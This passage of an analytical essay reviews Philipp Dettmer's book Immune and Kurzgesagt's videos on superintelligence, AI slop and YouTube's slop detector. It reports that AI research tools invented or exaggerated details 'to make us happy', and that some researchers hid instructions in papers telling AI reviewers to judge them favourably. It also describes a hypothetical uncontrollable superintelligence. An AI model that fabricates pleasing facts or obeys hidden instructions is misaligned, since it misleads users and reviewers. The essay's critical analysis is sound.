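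The immunologist Daniel Davis, then at the University of Manchester, reviewed the book for the journal Science in *Immunology meets the masses* (2021). The British publisher quotes the review as calling the book "fast-paced and full of wonder". Davis told Haupt that Dettmer was "really gifted in getting to the crux of things" and turning details into colourful metaphors. Haupt reports that Davis found the book accurate "for the most part". Davis has written three books on the subject himself, so his verdict is good evidence that the book is broadly reliable.

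Other reviewers mostly judged how easy the book was to follow. Marcia Welsh, in Library Journal, called it essential reading because its informal language and everyday comparisons make a very complex subject understandable, especially for young adults and people new to popular science. Ars Technica's review, *It's a good time to learn the immune system* (2022), praised the book's clarity and organisation and noted that Dettmer repeatedly tells readers it is only an introduction.

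In a 2022 review, Portland Book Review gave *Immune* four stars out of five. The reviewer found the subject still complex, with too many interactions at once, and wanted a glossary or a list of terms after each chapter. That seems fair, since Dettmer's summaries help people who read from beginning to end but not those who later forget a term such as "dendritic cell" and need to look it up.

Carney's review is the most detailed criticism of the book. He called it "a very good book" but gave it one star so that people looking for criticism would find his review. He liked the hot dog analogy and said he knew of no simpler explanation that kept the complexity. But he objected that Dettmer calls immune cells mindless robots and then describes them as angry or as making decisions, though he said every immunologist he has met talks this way. Another reader on the same page defended this as a teaching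 method, since "the B cell wants to know" is easier to follow than a list of molecules. The method works as long as readers remember that it is shorthand, and Dettmer does remind them.

Carney also disputes the book's advice on stress. Dettmer recommends reducing it because long-term stress weakens the immune system, while Carney thinks people should expose themselves to physical stress to become more resilient. Carney cites no evidence in his review. The two positions are closer than he suggests, because Dettmer also recommends exercise, which is a short physical stress, and someone can train hard and still try to worry less. Davis has since written about stress, exercise and boosting the immune system in his own book, *Self Defence*, according to New Humanist's *Book review* (2026).

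Measles is a better test of the book's accuracy. Several readers on Goodreads came away from it believing that the virus wipes out all the immunity a person has built up. The book's source list includes a 2019 study by Michael Mina and colleagues, who compared blood samples from unvaccinated children before and after measles. The children had lost between 11% and 73% of their range of antibodies, which is a serious but partial loss and a strong reason to vaccinate.

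Dettmer warns in the introduction that he has simplified wherever he could, that the book will not please every immunologist because they disagree about many details, and that someone will have to update it one day. These caveats cover open questions and later discoveries, but they do not excuse an exaggeration that a reader could correct from the book's own sources.

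## The videos on superintelligence and AI-generated content

Dettmer published *Immune* under his own name, so readers can attribute its judgements to him. Kurzgesagt's videos about artificial intelligence are narrated as "we" and present the studio's views. Dettmer shares responsibility for them as founder and long-time head writer, but he did not necessarily write them and may not agree with every line.

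The studio began covering AI in 2017, with videos on automation and on whether robots might deserve rights. Its most ambitious video on the subject, *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?*, was released on 6 August 2024. It lasts almost 17 minutes and is about what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves.

### From flatworms to superintelligence

Kurzgesagt starts its argument by defining intelligence as the ability to learn, reason, gain knowledge and skills, and use them to solve problems. Brains use a lot of energy, so most animals evolved only a narrow intelligence suited to a few tasks. Human ancestors slowly developed a general intelligence that could work on many kinds of problems, which the narrator compares to going from a screwdriver to a multi-tool. People then preserved what they learned, and knowledge grew faster than genes could change. The narrator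 says this is why humans rule the planet.

Early AI was narrow too. Each program did one kind of mental task, which people had to break into small steps. The narrator compares the programs of the 1960s to flatworms, and the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 to a bee.

The next step is self-learning systems. These use neural networks, large webs of artificial neurons that perform badly at first and improve through training on data. The video's best example is a program that learned chess in four hours in 2018 by playing against itself, then defeated the best specialised chess program. The narrator says such algorithms "write their own code", which is misleading because training usually changes only the numbers that set how strongly the neurons affect one another. The narrator warns viewers that this part is a massive oversimplification, and is right that developers do not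 fully understand what happens inside a trained network.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be able to learn any mental task that a human can. The narrator says ChatGPT is much broader than earlier systems but still narrow. An AGI might think faster than people, and its owner could copy it like any other software. The narrator imagines a million copies doing science day and night at ten times human speed. They would do as many hours of thinking as about 42 million people working 40-hour weeks, roughly five times the number of scientists in the world.

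If an AGI could do AI research, it could help build a better AI, which would be even better at AI research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of such improvements, each speeding up the next. It could end in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Humans might seem as stupid to it as squirrels do to humans.

The narrator lists benefits including cures for cancer and ageing, limitless energy and an end to climate change. The narrator also warns that people might use AGI to fight wars, design a virus that kills only people with green eyes, or build social media so addictive that users starve in front of their screens. Whoever controlled an AGI might also come to own the economy. The last danger is that a superintelligence could end civilisation and nobody would be able to stop it.

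The narrator gives little reason why a superintelligence would do this. He points out that humans have not been kind to less intelligent animals. But humans eat animals and take their land, and a machine would not need to do either. The comparison is worrying only if the machine's goals conflict with people's. The narrator admits that nobody knows what its goals would be, and leaves the possible futures to later videos.

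### How sure the studio is, and why

The narrator presents the history of brains and computers as fact and predicts without qualification that faster computers and more money will produce more powerful AI. The narrator is less sure about AGI, saying that nobody knows how to build it or what it could do. The narrator also says that the intelligence explosion might take months, years or decades, and that "this is all speculative".

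Kurzgesagt seems to have made the script more cautious while revising it. The source list published with the video quotes the script line by line, but the wording differs from the narration. It probably comes from an earlier draft. In that version, the "scary thing" about AGI is that it could arrive suddenly, and some researchers fear that self-improvement "may be inevitable". Neither remark is in the finished video. The draft also has an AGI that alters its own nature, while the finished video starts from the more modest assumption of AIs that do research.

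The studio cites a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues for its claim that most AI researchers expect AGI this century, "maybe already in a few years". The 289 researchers in the main sample gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2060 that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, which fits "this century". The support for "a few years" is thinner and comes mainly from an economic modelling paper with an average date of 2041 and an earliest possible date of 2028.

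The sources on the intelligence explosion are weaker than those on evolution, which are mostly journal articles. They include a list of questions and answers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an interview on the Future of Life Institute's blog and a few short papers. These describe how an explosion might work but contain no measurements of one. The studio also quotes a passage on open-ended self-improvement from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's paper *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

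Both institutes had received money from Open Philanthropy, which had also paid the studio for videos on the long-run future. Kurzgesagt discloses this at the top of the list, marks the sources concerned and says the funder had no influence on the video. Three experts gave feedback: Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a research fellow at Harvard; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Robert Miles, a doctoral student at the University of Nottingham. The same donor supported the studio and some of the argument's main advocates, which doesn't make the argument wrong but does give viewers a good reason to ask what sceptics think.

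The source list includes one such sceptic, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, though the narrator never mentions him. Fjelland argued in 2020 that AGI is impossible in principle. He revived Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not "in the world", meaning they do not live among people and things as humans do and so cannot acquire the understanding that comes from it. This is a serious objection to the claim that a machine could understand everything a human does. It is a weaker objection to the video's warning, because a machine could outperform people at research, or cause great harm, without understanding life as they do.

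A better objection is that research requires more than thought. A million AGIs could propose cancer drugs very quickly, but they would still have to wait for clinical trials. AI research itself depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power, and a million researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Good researchers can get more out of each experiment, so these limits would probably slow an intelligence explosion without ruling it out. The speed still matters a great deal. One of the studio's own sources distinguishes a takeoff of minutes, hours or days from one of months or years, because people would have a better chance to correct mistakes in the slower one.

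The studio's sources for the video described a GPT-4 that could handle undergraduate mathematics but failed at graduate level. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and teams of AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The narrator's description of AI as a narrow tool is therefore out of date. AI already helps to build better AI, which is the first step towards an intelligence explosion, although this does not show how fast the process can go.

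### A test of AI as a researcher

A year later, on 7 October 2025, Kurzgesagt released *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, a video about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in its training data. AI slop is low-quality material that people mass-produce with it. The narrator calls current AI "a very complex hammer" that does not understand what it is doing. This is consistent with the earlier video's warning about a possible "god in a box", which was about future machines.

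The video centres on the studio's attempt to use AI for research. Kurzgesagt combined its experience from several projects into one invented project, a video about brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine like ordinary stars. The team bought professional accounts for the leading AI models and used their "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports with links. The tools produced dozens of pages, and the team could trace more than 80% of the information to Wikipedia, scientific papers and other reasonable sources.

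The studio could not trace the rest, including details about the speed of storms on brown dwarfs and about their interiors. Experts the team consulted questioned exactly the same details. The studio concluded that the AI had invented them or stretched real findings to make brown dwarfs more interesting and "to make us happy". A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a motive, is that a language model produces text that resembles its training data, and an invented storm speed can look as plausible as a measured one.

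The team then read the better sources in full. One was a news article under a human journalist's name that had no sources of its own and read like lightly edited AI text. A detection tool gave it a "72% match".

That score is weak evidence. The chance that an AI wrote the article also depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and how common AI articles are on such sites, so a score of 72% does not mean a 72% chance. Detectors flag some human texts and miss some AI texts. The technology news site 404 Media quotes an estimate by the maker of the detector Pangram that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Even at that rate, checking a million human texts would produce about 100 false accusations. The studio knows that no detector can prove who wrote a text, and the article's missing sources were a better reason to distrust it than the score.

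The test is useful as an account of one working team's experience, but it does not measure how accurate AI is. The studio does not say how many claims it checked or how each model performed, and models have improved since. If four out of five facts are right but nobody can tell in advance which ones, someone has to check all five, and the same holds if the exact figure is somewhat different. AI could therefore save the studio time on its first reading, but much less on the roughly 100 hours it spends checking each video.

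### The loop of false claims

Some weeks later, the team came across a brown dwarf video on a fairly new channel. It had hundreds of thousands of views and contained all the details that the team had rejected. Kurzgesagt fears that an AI tool searching for brown dwarfs will find the transcript of a popular video and repeat its claims, with a link. Other people will then use the answer in articles and videos, each of which will look like another source. A reader who finds the same claim in five places may not realise that all five go back to one invention.

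The studio inferred from the video's structure and rhythm that AI wrote the script. This inference is plausible, but the channel and the studio's AI tools could also have taken the same false details from an older web page. In either case, the loop would work as the studio describes.

The narrator goes too far in suggesting that it may become impossible to know what is true. The team broke the loop in its own case by looking for original sources and asking experts, and anyone with the time can still do that. The more realistic danger is that false claims will take less effort to make and longer to check. People can also spread errors without AI. "Addiction" gave millions of viewers a distorted account of its subject years before ChatGPT existed.

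The scientific literature that the studio's checkers rely on also has problems. Kurzgesagt cites studies of millions of papers that found a sudden rise in words that AI models favour, a sign that many authors now write with AI. In July 2025, journalists discovered that some researchers had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, for AI reviewers to judge the work favourably. The hidden instructions are more alarming because they are an attempt to cheat, whereas an author who uses AI to correct a paper's English may still report sound results.

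Other evidence supports the studio's complaint that slop competes with researched work. 404 Media reported that AI-made history videos were drowning out videos by historians and anthropologists who spend weeks or months on each one. Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, called this "completely shocking". Creators like Kelly are not neutral, since they lose money when slop succeeds, but they are well placed to notice what appears next to their own videos.

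The title *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* overstates what the video shows. The narrator says only that channels like Kurzgesagt will become unviable if slop takes most of people's attention, and gives no figures for lost views or income. The warning ends with a sales pitch for a calendar and an art book, presented as a way to help the studio survive. Similarly, the superintelligence video's description offered viewers who were "scared of an AI takeover" a "Survival Kit for the Future". Much of the studio's income comes from its shop, so it has to advertise somewhere, but it also has a financial interest in viewers' fear of AI.

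### Creators' work and the studio's own use of AI

Kurzgesagt also accuses AI companies of "creative theft". The narrator says the companies have either bought from websites or stolen every Reddit comment, original YouTube video and drawing on the art site DeviantArt, without crediting or paying the people who made them.

Reddit has licensed its users' comments to Google and OpenAI, and users generally give a website broad rights over their posts when they sign up. Such a deal may be unfair to the users, who get nothing, but it is hard to call theft. That word better describes a company copying work without anyone's permission, although whether that breaks copyright law is disputed. "Every" is also an exaggeration, since Google has confirmed that it trains AI on YouTube videos but says it uses only some of them.

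The studio uses AI itself. The narrator mentions programming tools for animation and AI as a "faster google alternative", and compares them to the align button in a drawing program, which saves people from lining up boxes by hand. The studio also promises that people will continue to make its videos and that it "would rather quit than make AI slop".

The studio's use of AI could be called hypocritical. The narrator complains that Google's AI summarises websites instead of sending readers to them, but someone who uses AI in place of a search engine may skip those websites too. If AI companies stole their training material, the studio also benefits from the theft whenever it uses their products.

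The studio replies that AI is a tool, and that its staff still provide the creativity and check the results. This answers the complaint about quality, because slop is mainly a problem of people publishing unchecked material, but not the complaint about theft, since checking an AI's answer does nothing for the people whose work trained it. The align button is also a poor comparison, because anyone can see at once whether the boxes are in line, while the studio's own test showed that a false AI answer can look as good as a true one.

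Viewers cannot easily verify a channel's promise that people made its videos. In August 2026 the science creator Hank Green faced questions about his own use of AI. "You need to know that my words are mine," he said, according to Fortune (2026). He believed his words had been his own, but he had worked so fast that his process was no longer clear to him, and he wanted to be able to guarantee it in future. Kurzgesagt's promise would be easier to judge if the channel specified which tasks its staff may give to AI.

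### YouTube's detector and the copycats

YouTube had meanwhile begun to act against slop. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made this a priority for 2026 and admitted in his annual letter that "it's becoming harder to detect what's real and what's AI-generated". In January the platform closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers, according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The article also reports that the campaign was hurting "faceless" channels, whose makers never appear on camera, including those made entirely by people.

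In July, YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, explained which "inauthentic" videos are not allowed to earn money. Dellinger (2026), in *YouTube Cracks Down on 'Off-Putting Content' and AI Slop*, lists three kinds: generic and repetitive videos, off-putting and emotionally manipulative ones, and those with AI personas. Kurzgesagt's videos fit none of these categories, but they have no on-screen presenter and all share one narrator and one drawing style.

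On 31 July 2026 the studio announced that YouTube's detector had mistaken its work for slop. According to Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*, the studio had noticed strange changes in its view counts before a video about microscopic predators got some of the worst numbers in the channel's history. The studio asked YouTube, which confirmed that its system had flagged the video as AI-generated and penalised it. Kurzgesagt withdrew the video and promised to republish it with changes to improve it and avoid another penalty.

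This account of YouTube's confirmation comes from the studio. It described its contacts at YouTube as helpful and open, and hoped that the bug was "fixed for now". ATDb's *Have you heard?* (2026), a digest of creator news, also reported in August that YouTube had corrected the error, "at least for now".

Kotzer suggests that the cause may be Kurzgesagt's flat, simple drawing style, which has become very common and which AI models now often produce. A detector that learns to associate this style with slop may also flag the studio that the slop imitates. This is a guess, but it would explain why a channel with a long record of human work could fail the test.

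YouTube states in its general rules that it relies on automation alone only when its systems are highly confident that a video breaks the rules, and that a human reviews every appeal. Highly confident systems can still be wrong, and creators can appeal only if they know about the decision. Kurzgesagt at first saw only falling numbers and learned the reason from its contacts at YouTube. A small channel without such contacts might conclude that viewers had lost interest.

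By early September the studio had released a video about its undercover investigation into channels that copy it. In the video's description, reprinted by Young (2026) in *Techy Tuesdays*, the studio writes that "countless AI slop channels are relentlessly copying our work" and that it wanted to find out who was behind them. Because the studio was investigating the copying of its own work, outside confirmation of its findings would be valuable.

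Kurzgesagt wants YouTube to penalize copycats without penalizing Kurzgesagt, and these aims conflict. A detector typically gives each video a score, and YouTube has to decide how high a score leads to a penalty. Setting the limit lower catches more slop but also punishes more human work. Human reviewers could help with large channels, but they cannot watch the hundreds of hours of video that people upload every minute.

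The studio made a broader argument in a reply to its imitators, which Kottke (2026) quoted in December in *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation*. The studio warned that generative AI threatens "The Pain of Creation", the stage at which beginners can tell good work from bad but cannot yet produce good work themselves. The idea builds on remarks by the American radio producer Ira Glass. The studio argued that artists improve only by working through this painful stage, and that people who avoid it by letting an AI make the picture never acquire the skill.

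This is probably true of someone who only types requests. It is less clear for a learner who draws every day and uses AI for criticism or dull tasks, much as Kurzgesagt's animators use programming tools. The studio offers no evidence about how AI affects learners. The argument also hardly applies to the copycats, who presumably want income from YouTube and may not want to become artists.
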